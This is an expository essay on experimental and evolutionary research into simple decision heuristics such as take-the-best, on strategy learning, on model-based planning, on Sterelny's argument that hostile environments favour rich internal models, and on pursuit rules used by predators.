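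Gigerenzer and Brighton suggest that a mind equipped with simple heuristics suits a world whose future may change in unforeseen ways. A random split of the data can't test this. The investment study comes closer, because each method chose a portfolio for a month after its data ended, and 1/N did well. But 1/N can't be misled by past data because it uses none, whereas take-the-best depends on cue validities learned earlier. Relying on a single cue also makes a person easy to mislead if someone else controls that cue. The German city contest didn't test this weakness, because nobody had a reason to falsify cues such as whether a city has a football team.

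## What do experiments show about how people decide?

Take-the-best predicted about as well as regression in contests between computer programs, but those contests can't show whether anyone uses it. People's actual decisions don't always show this either. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that a short decision tree, in which a single cue decides each case, correctly predicted about 88% of London magistrates' bail decisions in new cases. The magistrates themselves said they considered many more facts, as the law requires. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer accept that the decisions alone can't show which account is right, because a rule that used all the cues also predicted them well. Psychologists have therefore designed tasks that let them watch people look up each cue.

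### Paying for information

In one task, participants play a stockbroker predicting which of two fictional companies' shares will earn more. Before choosing, they can buy up to four cues, which are facts about the companies such as whether each has financial reserves. Bröder (2000), in *Assessing the empirical validity of the "Take-The-Best" heuristic*, classified about 65% of participants as using take-the-best when cues were expensive, and about 15% when they were cheap or free. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, point out that Bröder's design favoured the heuristic, because he told participants how valid each cue was and sold the cues only in order of validity. Even so, about a third of participants didn't use take-the-best when cues were expensive.

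In experiments published in 2003, Newell and Shanks let people buy the cues in any order and recorded every purchase. They especially wanted to know whether people broke take-the-best's stopping rule by buying more cues after finding one that distinguished the two companies.

| Experiment | Participants | Pay for a correct answer (each cue cost 1p) | Trials on which people went on buying |
|---|---|---|---|
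| 1, cheap information | 8 | 10p | 64% |
| 1, expensive information | 8 | 5p | 15% |
| 2, with a hint about the cue order | 12 | 5p | 44% |
| 3, with the hint and no element of chance | 24 | 5p | 25% |

In the first experiment, participants had 60 practice trials to learn which cues were best, but most of them didn't. This was hard to learn because the cues' validities ranged only from 0.69 to 0.80. Only one of the 16 participants behaved throughout as if using take-the-best.

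The hint in the second experiment solved that problem but led people to buy more, perhaps because it implied that every cue was worth having. Only four of the 12 went on buying in fewer than a fifth of trials. Some participants said that chance had made them reluctant to rely on one cue, since a company that looked better on every cue could still lose. Newell and Shanks therefore removed chance from the third experiment, so that the company with the higher value always won.

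They give the share of take-the-best users in that experiment as 75%, but this refers to the 16 people who ranked the cues correctly and bought them in that order. Of all 24 participants, 11 followed that order and also stopped on time in more than 80% of trials. Over the 120 trials, take-the-best would have earned about £3.50, compared with about £3.00 for guessing and £1.20 for buying every cue. One participant bought every cue and made £0.75, while another, who always stopped at the first distinguishing cue, was equally accurate and made £3.47.

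The third experiment also included eight pairs of companies for which take-the-best gives the wrong answer, because the remaining cues together outweigh the best one. Eleven participants got all eight wrong, as users of take-the-best should. Only two did when the same pairs appeared on paper with every cue visible for free. Evidently, many people who relied on one cue when they had to pay for cues one at a time considered others when they could see them all.

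### Learning which strategy pays

People may also differ because they have to find out from experience which strategy works. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed a theory of how they do it, called strategy selection learning. A person has an expectation *q* for each strategy and chooses among strategies in proportion to these expectations:

probability of choosing strategy *i* = *q*(*i*) / sum of *q* over all strategies

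In Rieskamp and Otto's account, people add whatever a strategy earns to their expectation of it. Lieder and Griffiths's *When to use which heuristic* describes one of their experiments, in which two groups made 168 investment decisions with feedback. One group's environment favoured take-the-best, and the other's favoured a weighted-additive strategy, which weights every cue by its validity and adds up the results. Each group's choices gradually moved towards the strategy that suited its environment. In all four of their studies, Rieskamp and Otto found that, after enough learning, the best-performing strategy also best predicted people's choices.

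In *The importance of learning when making inferences*, Rieskamp (2008) applied the theory to another share experiment, in which 24 people could buy up to six cues at 1p each and earned 7p for a correct answer. Buying all six left a profit of at most 1p, whereas guessing earned 3.5p on average. Rieskamp estimated that participants began with a 59% chance of using the weighted-additive strategy and a 41% chance of using take-the-best, although anyone who had worked out the payoffs in advance would have bought few cues from the start. The average settings he estimated give starting expectations of about 74 for weighted-additive and 52 for take-the-best. Ten correct answers from take-the-best, each worth 6p after the cost of one cue, would raise its expectation to 112 and the chance of using it to 60%.

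Other studies have also found that people initially prefer to use all the available information. In *The environment matters*, Kämmer, Gaissmaier and Czienskowski (2013) had 240 people choose between oil-drilling sites, alone or in pairs, with free access to six cues. Participants did better from the start where the weighted-additive strategy worked best, which suggests that it was their default. Where take-the-best worked best, they had to learn to switch to it, and pairs learned faster than individuals. Some people never learn to leave information out. *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell's (2008) review of their own experiments, mentions a study in which 38% of participants kept paying for a cue that was objectively useless.

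On the whole, though, people adapt. Across 11 experimental conditions that Bröder and Newell compare, the share of people using take-the-best rose with its payoff relative to that of the weighted-additive strategy (a correlation of 0.83). People adapted much less well when the environment changed. After 80 trials in one environment, most participants kept using the strategy they had learned there, even though it no longer had the higher payoff, and a hint about the change helped only a little.

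### Is it easier to ignore information?

Advocates of simple heuristics have often argued that weighing many cues takes too much mental effort. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested this by having some participants count the nines in a stream of digits while choosing between shares. In this environment take-the-best paid slightly more. If it were also less demanding, more of the distracted participants should have used it, but only 26% did, compared with 60% of the others. Bröder and Newell conclude that weighing a few visible cues takes little effort, and that the distraction made it harder to work out which strategy paid best.

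The result was different when people had to remember the cues. In another experiment, participants memorised details about suspects in a fictional crime and later judged which of two was more likely to be guilty. Distraction made take-the-best more common in this task. Response times from several such experiments also fit the heuristic, since people whose choices matched take-the-best took longer when it would have required them to recall more cues before finding one that distinguished the options.

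These memory experiments are arguably the fairer test of take-the-best, because Gigerenzer's group originally intended it to describe how people search what they already know. Even when cues are shown on a screen, weighing them gets harder as their number grows. In a study summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Heuristic Mind*, people judged which of two diamonds was more valuable. More of them used a simple heuristic when the diamonds had eight attributes than when they had four, and those who still tried to weigh all eight made many errors. A preference for using every cue may therefore be common mainly when cues are few and easy to see.

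### Recognition alone, or recognition and knowledge?

In the original version of the recognition heuristic, Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer wrote that if a person recognises only one of two options, "no other information can reverse the choice determined by recognition". Hutchinson and Gigerenzer cite the finding that Americans judged the sizes of German cities more accurately than those of American cities, where they often recognised both names and so couldn't use recognition to choose between them. This supports the less-is-more effect, in which recognising fewer options can lead to more accurate judgments, but it doesn't show that people ignore everything except recognition. The effect could also arise if they treated recognition as a strong cue and combined it with others.

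Someone who picks Hamburg over a town they have never heard of might be relying on the familiar name, or might know that Hamburg has a large port, so choices between a famous city and an obscure one don't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can test this better by giving people knowledge that counts against the option they recognise. Bröder and Newell cite five studies in which people rarely ignored such information.

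Defenders of the heuristic reply that group averages can hide individuals who do rely on recognition alone. Thorsten Pachur, Bröder and Julian Marewski looked at individuals under conditions that suited the heuristic. Recognition was highly valid, participants had acquired it naturally, and they answered from memory. Further knowledge still affected the decisions of half the participants. The original claim is therefore too strong for people in general, though it may be true of many.

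### Planning in the two-step task

None of these experiments tests whether people use a world model to work out where an action will lead. The best-known task that does comes from *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw et al., 2011). Participants first choose between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink pair of symbols 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and choosing B reverses these probabilities. Participants then choose a symbol from the pair they have reached, and either win money or don't. Each pink or blue symbol has its own probability of paying out, which drifts slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

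Suppose someone chooses A, ends up at the blue pair against the odds, and wins. A model-free learner, which learns how good actions are from the rewards that follow them, raises its estimate of A and tends to choose A again. A model-based learner also knows where A and B usually lead. Since B is the more reliable way to reach the blue pair, it now tends to choose B. If it thinks that the best pink symbol pays 50% of the time and the best blue one 70%, it calculates

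value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

This is planning in a very small world. The two learners differ only after a rare transition:

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | repeat | repeat |
| Usual transition, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, win | repeat | switch |
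| Rare transition, no win | switch | repeat |

Daw's participants showed signs of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare. The researchers described this with a mixture:

value of a first choice = *w* × model-based value + (1 − *w*) × model-free value

For a typical participant, *w* was about 0.4. Brain activity in the striatum, which researchers had associated mainly with model-free learning, also reflected both kinds of value.

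Later work suggests that studies using the original task may have underestimated how much people plan. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare showed in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free learners. When they explained the task more fully, participants planned nearly all the time. Both the earlier and later results show that people can use a world model when they know how a situation works and it has only a few possible outcomes. The task doesn't measure how often they do so in more complicated situations, and it doesn't test take-the-best, because a model-free learner doesn't search through cues.

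### How do people choose a strategy?

If people have a toolbox of strategies, they need some way to choose among them. Todd and Gigerenzer suggest that people pick heuristics that suit their situation, but Lieder and Griffiths object that Todd and Gigerenzer don't explain how people do this. Take-the-best, for example, works well when the best cue matters much more than the rest. It might seem that people have to know a lot about the environment before they can tell that they can ignore most of it.

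In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths point out two problems with the proposal that people choose a strategy by comparing the advantages and drawbacks of every option. A full comparison would usually take longer than simply using the most accurate strategy. The person would also need a way to choose how to make the comparison, and then a way to choose that, which leads to an infinite regress.

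Rieskamp and Otto's theory avoids the regress because people don't have to compare strategies. They become more likely to use strategies that have earned more, much as the model-free learner in the two-step task becomes more likely to choose A. But this requires repeated feedback and only teaches people which strategy works best on average. In 2015, Lieder and Griffiths tested whether people can do better. They gave 120 participants 30 loan decisions in which take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy always disagreed, and each was right half the time. Anyone who stuck to one strategy, or learned only how well each did on average, would be right 50% of the time, but participants were right 64.6% of the time.

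Lieder and Griffiths take this as evidence that people use each problem's features to predict which strategy will do best on it. But participants didn't measurably improve over the 30 decisions, and Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that participants might have used a single, more complex strategy throughout.

Memory can also narrow the choice of strategy without any deliberation. Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler argue that people often lack the information that most strategies need. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two cities, and knows nothing else about either, can use recognition but not take-the-best. This doesn't explain how people choose when several strategies remain.

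Lieder and Griffiths's own theory is that people choose strategies in a resource-rational way, which means making the best use of limited time and mental capacity. The value of using a strategy on a problem is

value = expected reward − cost of the time it takes

and people learn to predict both parts from experience. In one experiment, participants had four minutes per round to win as many points as they could from gambles, in conditions where thinking mostly wasted time. The share of problems in which they looked at any payoffs fell from 37% to 19%, and they won more points per second. In another, small gambles became the only way to win points after two rounds in which they had hardly been worth the time. Participants who had looked into 49% of these gambles just after the change were looking into 59% by the end. They learned to think less when thinking didn't pay and more when it did.

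*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* reports that a computer search for strategies that balance reward against effort rediscovered both take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy. The researchers tested the method's predictions on more than 2,300 people. On this view, nobody has to assume a toolbox of strategies, because both strategies follow from the task's rewards and the effort it requires.

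The resource-rational account also has a weakness in explaining how people save information. In their 2015 simulations of take-the-best, Lieder and Griffiths chose the features that the simulated person uses to pick a strategy, including the difference between the number of cues that favour each option. The person would have to look up every cue to calculate this difference, and using take-the-best after that would not save any information. The features could still help someone who sees all the cues at once, as participants did in the loan experiment. A person who has to pay for cues, or recall them one by one, would need some other indication of which strategy to use.

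Bröder and Newell raise the possibility that people use a single process rather than separate tools, collecting evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. With a low threshold this looks like take-the-best, and with a high one it looks like the weighted-additive strategy. They found the two accounts hard to tell apart with the data they had in 2008. The threshold account also replaces the problem of how people select a strategy with the problem of how they set the threshold.

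### Learning strategies from realistic problems

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) try to explain behaviour without hand-written heuristics. They used the language model Claude 2 to generate thousands of realistic prediction problems, such as estimating a person's weight from the calories they eat. They then trained a neural network on these problems until it could learn a new one from a few examples. This process, called meta-learning, gives the network ecological priors, or expectations about what everyday problems are usually like. Finally, they gave the network the tasks people had done in 15 earlier experiments.

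Some of those experiments asked people to learn how one quantity depends on another. About 75% of the relationships Claude had generated were linear, and most of these sloped upwards. The network learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do. It also predicted people's guesses more accurately than a similar network the researchers had trained on hand-specified relationships. The comparison was closer in experiments on sorting objects into categories. In one, Jagadish and colleagues estimate that their network best described 43% of people, against 41% for an older statistical model.

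The results on decision-making are the most relevant to heuristics. The researchers trained three versions of the network on about 7,000 problems each. In one set, the attributes came in order of importance. In another, they all pointed in the same direction as the answer. In the third, Claude had no special instructions. The researchers used a Gini coefficient to measure how much each version concentrated on a few attributes. The coefficient is zero if all attributes have equal weight and rises as the weights become more unequal.

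| What the network could expect | Gini coefficient | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes in order of importance | 0.34 | relying on one attribute |
| Attributes that all point the same way | 0.07 | equal weights |
| Neither | 0.18 | weighted combination |

In an earlier study by Marcel Binz and colleagues, people had used the same three strategies in the corresponding conditions. When people had neither kind of information, the network best explained the choices of an estimated 73% of them in an experiment with two attributes and 63% in one with four. The alternatives included single-cue and equal-weight strategies.

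The network therefore arrived at something like the familiar heuristics by adapting to its problems. But the researchers had built in much of the structure that favours each heuristic by telling Claude to rank the attributes in one set of problems and align them in another. Networks trained on hand-specified problems showed the same pattern. The network also matches one-reason decisions only loosely. Its Gini coefficient of 0.34 lies between the 0.38 for weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which always give the same choices as take-the-best, and the 0.25 for weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which sometimes don't. And because the network receives all the attributes at once, it can't explain when people stop looking for more, which is where Newell and Shanks's participants differed most from take-the-best.

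## Why might hostile environments favour rich internal models?

In the share experiments, psychologists fixed in advance how well each cue predicted a company's earnings. The fictional companies couldn't make themselves look better than they were, though real companies often do. Sterelny sees this as a general weakness in the evidence for simple heuristics. On page 208 of *Thought in a Hostile World*, he complains that the test cases "rarely involve competitive, interacting, responsive aspects of the environment"; a fly ball, for example, doesn't change course to avoid the fielder.

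He had predicted on page 53, based on an argument about how minds evolve, that rules of thumb good enough for catching a ball would fail at detecting a liar. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig quote both passages in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* and respond with a computer tournament.

### The argument in steps

Spurrett and other commentators describe the argument in enough detail to set it out step by step:

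1. In a transparent environment, where cues are reliable, a single-cue detection system like that of the corpse-removing ants is enough. Cockroaches have another such system, which makes them run from a puff of air that may come from a striking toad.
2. In a translucent environment, the cues are ambiguous. Things that matter in different ways can look the same, as thick and thin ice on a lake often do, and things that matter in the same way can look different.
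3. An environment is hostile when other organisms cause the ambiguity because they gain by it. Fireflies find mates by approaching a particular sequence of flashes, and some predators produce the same sequence to lure them. Some beetles live off ants by imitating the ants' chemical signals and the gestures that prompt them to hand over food. A detection system is easy to exploit because a deceiver has to fake only one cue.
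4. Robust tracking gives some protection. Reed warblers, whose nests cuckoos use for their own eggs, judge a suspicious egg by its size, colour and shape, by when it appeared, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo nearby. A cuckoo's egg of the right colour can still give itself away.
5. Some animals also have response breadth, which means that they can respond to the same thing in several ways. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on the circumstances.
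6. An animal that combines robust tracking with response breadth has decoupled representations, which aren't tied to any one behaviour. Sterelny regards them as similar to beliefs, and calls true beliefs a "fuel for success" because they help an animal do many different things.

A mind with rich internal models evolves only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and one drawback is slowness. Schulz notes in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that decisions based on representations tend to be slower than reflexes. A cockroach that looked for further signs of a toad before fleeing might be eaten.

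Hostility alone supports only part of this argument. It gives an animal a reason to check several cues, but a warbler could do that with a simple rule, such as rejecting any egg that looks wrong in two respects. Response breadth needs a further explanation, such as the animal having many options whose value varies with the situation.

### How much faking makes a second cue worthwhile?

Deception stops working if it makes a cue completely uninformative. Browne points out that an edible moth gains nothing by copying the warning colours of a toxic one unless those colours signal toxicity. An animal in a hostile environment therefore often faces a cue that is less informative than it was but still useful. An example with invented numbers shows when the animal should start checking a second cue.

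A bird meets toxic and edible insects equally often, and eating a toxic insect is as bad for it as passing up an edible one. Warning colour appears on 90% of the toxic insects. It also appears on a share *m* of the edible ones, the mimics. A bitter smell occurs in 80% of toxic insects and 20% of edible ones, and within each group it is independent of colour. If the bird sees a coloured insect and hasn't smelled it,

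probability that it is toxic = 0.9 / (0.9 + *m*)

If the bird also notices the smell, it multiplies 0.9 by 0.8 and *m* by 0.2. If it checks and finds no smell, it multiplies 0.9 by 0.2 and *m* by 0.8.

| What the bird knows about a coloured insect | Probability of toxicity, 5% mimicry | Probability of toxicity, 50% mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Colour, with the smell | 0.99 | 0.88 |
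| Colour, without the smell | 0.82 | 0.31 |

Because both errors are equally bad, the bird should avoid an insect that is more likely than not to be toxic. With 5% mimicry it should avoid every coloured insect, so there is no point in smelling them. With 50% mimicry it should eat the coloured insects that don't smell. The smell starts to affect the decision when mimicry passes 22.5%. Plain insects are always worth eating in this example, even if they smell.

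A bird that relies on colour chooses correctly 92.5% of the time with 5% mimicry, but only 70% of the time with 50% mimicry. At 50% mimicry, using both colour and smell raises accuracy to 81%, which supports Sterelny, but smell alone would give 80%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from no longer relying on colour, rather than from combining the cues. A rule as simple as take-the-best could do nearly as well if the bird relearned which cue to trust.

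A bird that avoids every coloured insect has trouble relearning, because it never tastes one and so gets no evidence that many of them are now edible. Extra cues can also do harm if the bird uses them badly. If it avoided only insects with both colour and smell, it would do well under heavy mimicry, but with 5% mimicry it would be right only 85.5% of the time, less often than a bird that went by colour alone. To use both cues well at every level of mimicry, the bird needs some estimate of how common mimics are.

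### Which mistakes matter?

The bird's two errors were equally bad, but often one error is worse than the other. A cockroach that runs from a draught wastes a little energy, while one that ignores a toad dies. Sterelny argues that natural selection can therefore favour a mechanism that makes more mistakes, provided they are the less harmful kind. He thinks this applies only to mechanisms that drive one specific behaviour.

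Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tests this reasoning with a mathematical model. An animal gets a fitness payoff of 1 for responding correctly, 0.5 for fleeing from nothing, and 0.1 for failing to flee from a predator. If *p* is the probability that a predator is present, *a* the rate of false alarms and *b* the rate of missed predators, then

expected fitness = *p* × [(1 − *b*) + 0.1*b*] + (1 − *p*) × [0.5*a* + (1 − *a*)]

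Autzen compares two mechanisms, one cautious and the other less so:

| Mechanism | False alarms | Missed predators | Fitness if predators are present half the time | Fitness if predators are present 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cautious | 5% | 10% | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Cautious | 10% | 5% | 0.953 | 0.950 |

Selection favours the cautious mechanism when predators are common, as Sterelny would expect, but the less cautious one when they are rare, even though missing a predator is just as harmful. Autzen calls Sterelny's claim an instance of the base-rate fallacy because it does not account for how often predators are present. The claim holds if a predator is as likely to be present as absent.

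The same correction applies to the bird. If only a tenth of the insects were toxic and half of the edible ones were mimics, even a coloured insect with a bitter smell would have only a 0.44 probability of being toxic. The bird should then eat everything without checking either cue. How much information an animal needs depends on how common the dangers are and how much each mistake matters, as well as on how hostile the environment is.

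Sterelny's other claim concerns decoupled representations. Suppose an animal's belief that a toad is nearby affects where it feeds and sleeps as well as whether it runs. A false alarm may be harmless for one of these decisions and very harmful for another. Sterelny conjectures that there is then no reason to reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other, so selection favours more reliable mechanisms. Autzen finds that this can be right, given a suitable evolutionary model and definition of reliability. On the natural definition, one mechanism is more reliable than another if it has a lower rate of one error and no higher rate of the other. This definition can't rank the two mechanisms in the table, since each has a lower rate of one error and a higher rate of the other.

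If the conjecture is right, it connects the two halves of Sterelny's theory. According to *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on the book, Sterelny accepts that a single cue could in principle produce a decoupled representation. He thinks this is unlikely to evolve, because a single cue is too unreliable a basis for a state that guides so much behaviour.

### What counts as decoupled?

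Papineau agrees that decoupled representations were a crucial stage in the evolution of cognition, but thinks Sterelny defines them badly. A vervet monkey that sometimes hides from an eagle and sometimes only becomes more alert may just be making finer distinctions. It might have one state for a nearby eagle and another for a distant one, each tied to a single response. It would then have several detection systems and nothing like a belief. Sterelny replies that the monkey's representation of the eagle as such is still not tied to any one response.

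Papineau proposes that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when the animal has different motives. An animal's representation of a fruit tree would qualify if it led the animal to the tree for shade when hot and for food when hungry, but not if the animal was responding to the tree's shadow and its fruit as separate features.

When we date the evolution of decoupling depends on how we define it. Sterelny conjectures that it may not have fully emerged until great apes began to track what others were thinking. Papineau's definition could include rats. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If it has learned only to link the bell with pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has also learned what pressing produces, it will press only when it wants food, and it could learn to pull a chain for water when the same bell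 rings. Its representation of the bell would then serve two motives. Papineau argues that Sterelny must accept that rats can learn this way, because Sterelny's explanation of some well-known rat experiments depends on it.

The psychologist Tony Dickinson found that rats stop pressing a lever for food if food arrives just as often when they don't press. But if a brief flash comes before each of those extra deliveries, the rats keep pressing, apparently because the flash accounts for the extra food. They seem to distinguish a real causal connection from a coincidence. Sterelny and Papineau agree that this knowledge isn't decoupled from a specific behaviour, because the experiments show the rats using it for only one thing. Papineau suspects that it is just a tendency to press the lever when hungry. He thinks an important question is how some animals came to represent causes explicitly, so that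 they could combine what they knew and reason about new situations. A world model needs something like these explicit representations to predict the effects of actions the agent has never tried.

*Decoupled Representation* makes the related objection that a wide range of responses and decoupled representations don't require each other by definition. An animal might choose among many responses using only what it currently senses, or use long-term memory and general knowledge to make a single yes-or-no decision. Wide response ranges and decoupled representations may go together in practice, but that would be an empirical finding.

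Christensen (2009) goes further in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, arguing that decoupling as Sterelny defines it fails to capture what is distinctive about beliefs and is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. If so, hostility can't explain why some animals have decoupled representations and others don't, because nearly all do. Hostility might still help explain how elaborate the representations become, but Sterelny would need a different definition to say what had become more elaborate.

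Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny's theory in a thesis, concluding that it doesn't need major revision, but accepts that it contains little detail about how simple control gradually becomes complex control. The theory also describes behaviour too neatly as an input followed by an output, when much behaviour involves continuous coordination. An outfielder using the gaze heuristic, for example, changes the angle of gaze by running and continually adjusts the running in response to that angle. Sterelny's contrast between detection systems and belief-like states therefore leaves out one of the best-known heuristics.

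### From beliefs to plans

Hostile environments may explain belief-like states, but an animal also needs goals before it can plan, and Sterelny thinks the argument from hostility doesn't extend to goals. As Spurrett explains, Sterelny holds that the inside of the body is usually transparent. An animal's organs survive or die together, so they have nothing to gain by deceiving one another, and selection should make signals such as thirst clearer over time. An animal that simply drinks when thirsty doesn't need to represent drinking as a goal and reason about how to achieve it. If drives conflict, a fixed ranking can often settle which comes first.

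Sterelny thinks that humans, and perhaps a few other species, have preferences that go beyond drives. The advantages he lists include coping with new needs and choosing more efficiently when many actions are available. These advantages relate to variety and change, and would apply even without deception.

Spurrett rejects the contrast between beliefs and goals. He argues that the inside of the body can become only so transparent, and that an animal with belief-like states about the outside world may also gain from tracking how valuable different outcomes are. Papineau doubts that drives and preferences differ in kind. Many birds and mammals can learn to value a landmark they pass on the way to food, so acquiring new wants isn't unique to humans and their relatives. On either view, getting from a hostile environment to planning involves more steps than the slogan about catching liars suggests.

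Hostile environments most directly favour rich internal models when the hostile agent is itself intelligent. Checking more cues helps a warbler detect a cuckoo's egg, which either matches its own or doesn't. But a human liar can choose which cues to show, so cues that all agree may only mean that the liar is careful. Asking what the speaker wants, and what they would say if the opposite were true, helps in a way that counting cues can't, but it requires at least a rough model of the speaker. This fits Sterelny's conjecture about great apes, though it is a reason to model minds rather than the world in general.

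### Informational load and three ways to meet it

In *Cognitive Load and Human Decision*, a 2006 chapter on informational load, Sterelny broadened the argument beyond deception to other things that can make information hard to get or interpret.

Judging a neighbour's character can be cognitively demanding. Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, describes a difficulty that the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles raise for theories of reputation. Someone who refuses to help another person may be a freeloader, or may be punishing the other person for freeloading. An onlooker has to know what happened earlier to tell the two apart. Sterelny also argues in the same chapter that the demands on human decision-makers have grown over the past 10,000 years. Foragers plan hours or days ahead, perhaps a week. Subsistence farmers wait months for a harvest, and people who pay into a pension wait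 decades.

The 2006 chapter describes three ways in which people meet a high informational load:

- Evolved modules are specialised mental mechanisms for kinds of information that stay the same over evolutionary time.
- In informational niche construction, each generation shapes the surroundings in which the next one learns. This works for problems that change too fast for a module to evolve.
- Epistemic technology stores information outside the mind, for example in marks, signs and written records. Sterelny considers this strategy the least sensitive to the pace of change.

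Socially organised learning and external storage both reduce how much of the world an individual has to model unaided. A child who learns from adults which plants are poisonous doesn't need to work it out from symptoms and near-misses, but still has to remember it. Someone who reads a warning on a bottle doesn't even need to remember. Browne draws on this part of Sterelny's thinking to object to the idea that knowledge of snakes or toxic plants is innate. He argues that building such facts into the brain would be wasteful when children can reliably learn them from the people around them.

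A high informational load is therefore not in itself an argument for a rich internal model, because people can also make their environment more transparent, so that a simple rule works again. A shopper who buys mushrooms at a supermarket can rely on one cue, that the shop sells them, because other people have done the difficult work of telling edible species from deadly ones. Public authorities similarly created several of the cues in the German city contest, since they decide which towns are state capitals and assign the letters on licence plates. Take-the-best did well there partly because institutions had already turned complicated facts into clear yes-or-no cues.

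Sterelny's later chapter comes close to Gigerenzer's position here. In presenting the case for economic models of behaviour, it suggests that people are probably far from ideally rational but, with practice and support from their environment, can use heuristics that approximate ideal rationality in a limited set of important situations. The two accounts then differ less about whether simple rules work than about who ensures that the cues those rules use are reliable.

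Browne explains that everyone gains if everyone signals honestly, but each individual gains even more by lying while the others stay honest. This makes cooperation of this kind fragile. Sterelny regards such cooperation as one of the main causes of human intelligence. As people cooperated more, they could learn more from one another, and better learning made new forms of cooperation possible. In this part of the theory, advanced human cognition owes at least as much to reducing hostility as to coping with it.

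### Can evolution settle the dispute?

These arguments depend on claims about the distant past that are hard to check. Browne begins his review by quoting the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who wrote in 1990 that "we know essentially nothing about the evolution of our cognitive capabilities" and might never know much. Browne thinks Sterelny's work shows that such general scepticism is too pessimistic. Sterelny's theory draws on living animals whose behaviour researchers can study, such as warblers and cuckoos. But to show that deception did cause human ancestors to evolve richer minds, and not just that it could have, researchers would also need to know how much those ancestors gained from better information, what disadvantages the extra brainpower brought, and which simpler solutions were available.

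Gigerenzer's school has the same problem when it appeals to evolution. It has argued that natural selection gives us reason to think people decide by simple heuristics and not as rational choice theory describes. Schulz (2011), in *Gigerenzer's evolutionary arguments against rational choice theory*, finds these arguments unconvincing because we know too little about our past to tell whether their premises are true. Amitani (2008), in *The Frequency Hypothesis and Evolutionary Arguments*, criticises Gigerenzer's related claim that people evolved to reason about probabilities as frequencies ("3 out of 10"), and gives reasons to doubt that frequencies were the more adaptive format.

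These criticisms don't affect the results of the prediction contests and experiments, since take-the-best can be accurate whether or not anyone evolved to use it. But they do weaken the inference that people must have good heuristics because evolution would have provided them. *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* tests that inference with simulated evolution. With only 10 cues and 50 decisions, there are about 10^72 possible toolboxes of heuristics for evolution to search through. In preliminary results, the simulated populations evolved toolboxes that were good enough to survive with, but not ecologically rational.

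## Do predators and prey use simple rules or internal models?

Biologists can film a hawk chasing a duck, or a mouse running from a robot, and work out which decision rules would produce the same movements. Chases are a good test because the target, unlike a fly ball, reacts, and because the two accounts imply different behaviour. An animal that follows a feedback rule keeps correcting its course in response to what it senses, while one with an internal model can also act on what it expects, such as where the duck will be in a moment.

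### Steering without a forecast

The gaze heuristic, in which an outfielder keeps the angle of gaze constant, works once the ball is high in the air. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) gives a second version for a ball that is still climbing, in which the player runs so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate. If the image speeds up, the ball will land behind the player, who has to back up. If it slows down, the ball will land in front, and the player has to run in faster.

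Players who worked out the landing point in advance could sprint straight there and wait. In the experiments Gigerenzer cites, players set their running speed by the angle of gaze and caught the ball while still running, and skilled outfielders ran in a slight arc. People were also bad at judging where a ball would land, but this is weaker evidence because their brains may use an estimate they can't report.

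A hunting animal has an even simpler option, direct pursuit, which means heading straight for the prey and correcting whenever it moves. The hunter turns in proportion to the angle between its heading and the line of sight, the straight line from hunter to prey:

turning rate = *k* × angle between heading and line of sight

The constant *k* sets how strongly the hunter corrects. In direct pursuit, the hunter always aims at where the prey is now, so it tends to end up chasing from behind. Suppose the hunter moves at 5 metres per second, and the prey starts 10 metres to the north and moves east at 3 metres per second. Direct pursuit takes about 3.1 seconds. The hunter could catch the prey in 2.5 seconds by heading far enough east of north to match the prey's eastward speed. The prey would then stay due north of the hunter while the gap closed at 4 metres per second.

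Proportional navigation gets a hunter close to this faster course without any calculation of where the two will meet. The rule is

turning rate = *N* × rotation rate of the line of sight

If the hunter in the example sets off due north, the prey drifts to the right, and the line of sight begins to rotate at 0.3 radians, or 17.2 degrees, per second. With *N* = 3, the hunter turns right at 51.6 degrees per second. The drift slows as the hunter turns. Once it stops, the two are on a collision course and the hunter can go straight. It doesn't need to know how far away the prey is, how fast it is moving, or that they will meet 7.5 metres east of where the prey started. Sailors learn the same geometry to avoid collisions. If an approaching boat stays in the same direction as it gets closer, they have to change course.

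### Hawks and flies

Gigerenzer argues that the gaze heuristic evolved for hunting and that people later found new uses for it, such as catching balls. Researchers who mounted cameras on hawks' heads found that the birds fly straight at stationary targets but hold a constant angle to moving ones. Gigerenzer says bats do the equivalent with echoes. Success also depends on how often an animal can correct its course. He puts the rate at about 200 corrections a second for birds of prey and 10 for people, and notes that prey that can correct faster than the hunter may escape even if the hunter follows the rule perfectly. Engineers use the same principle in the Sidewinder, an American air-to-air missile that homes in on a heat source by keeping its angle of approach constant.

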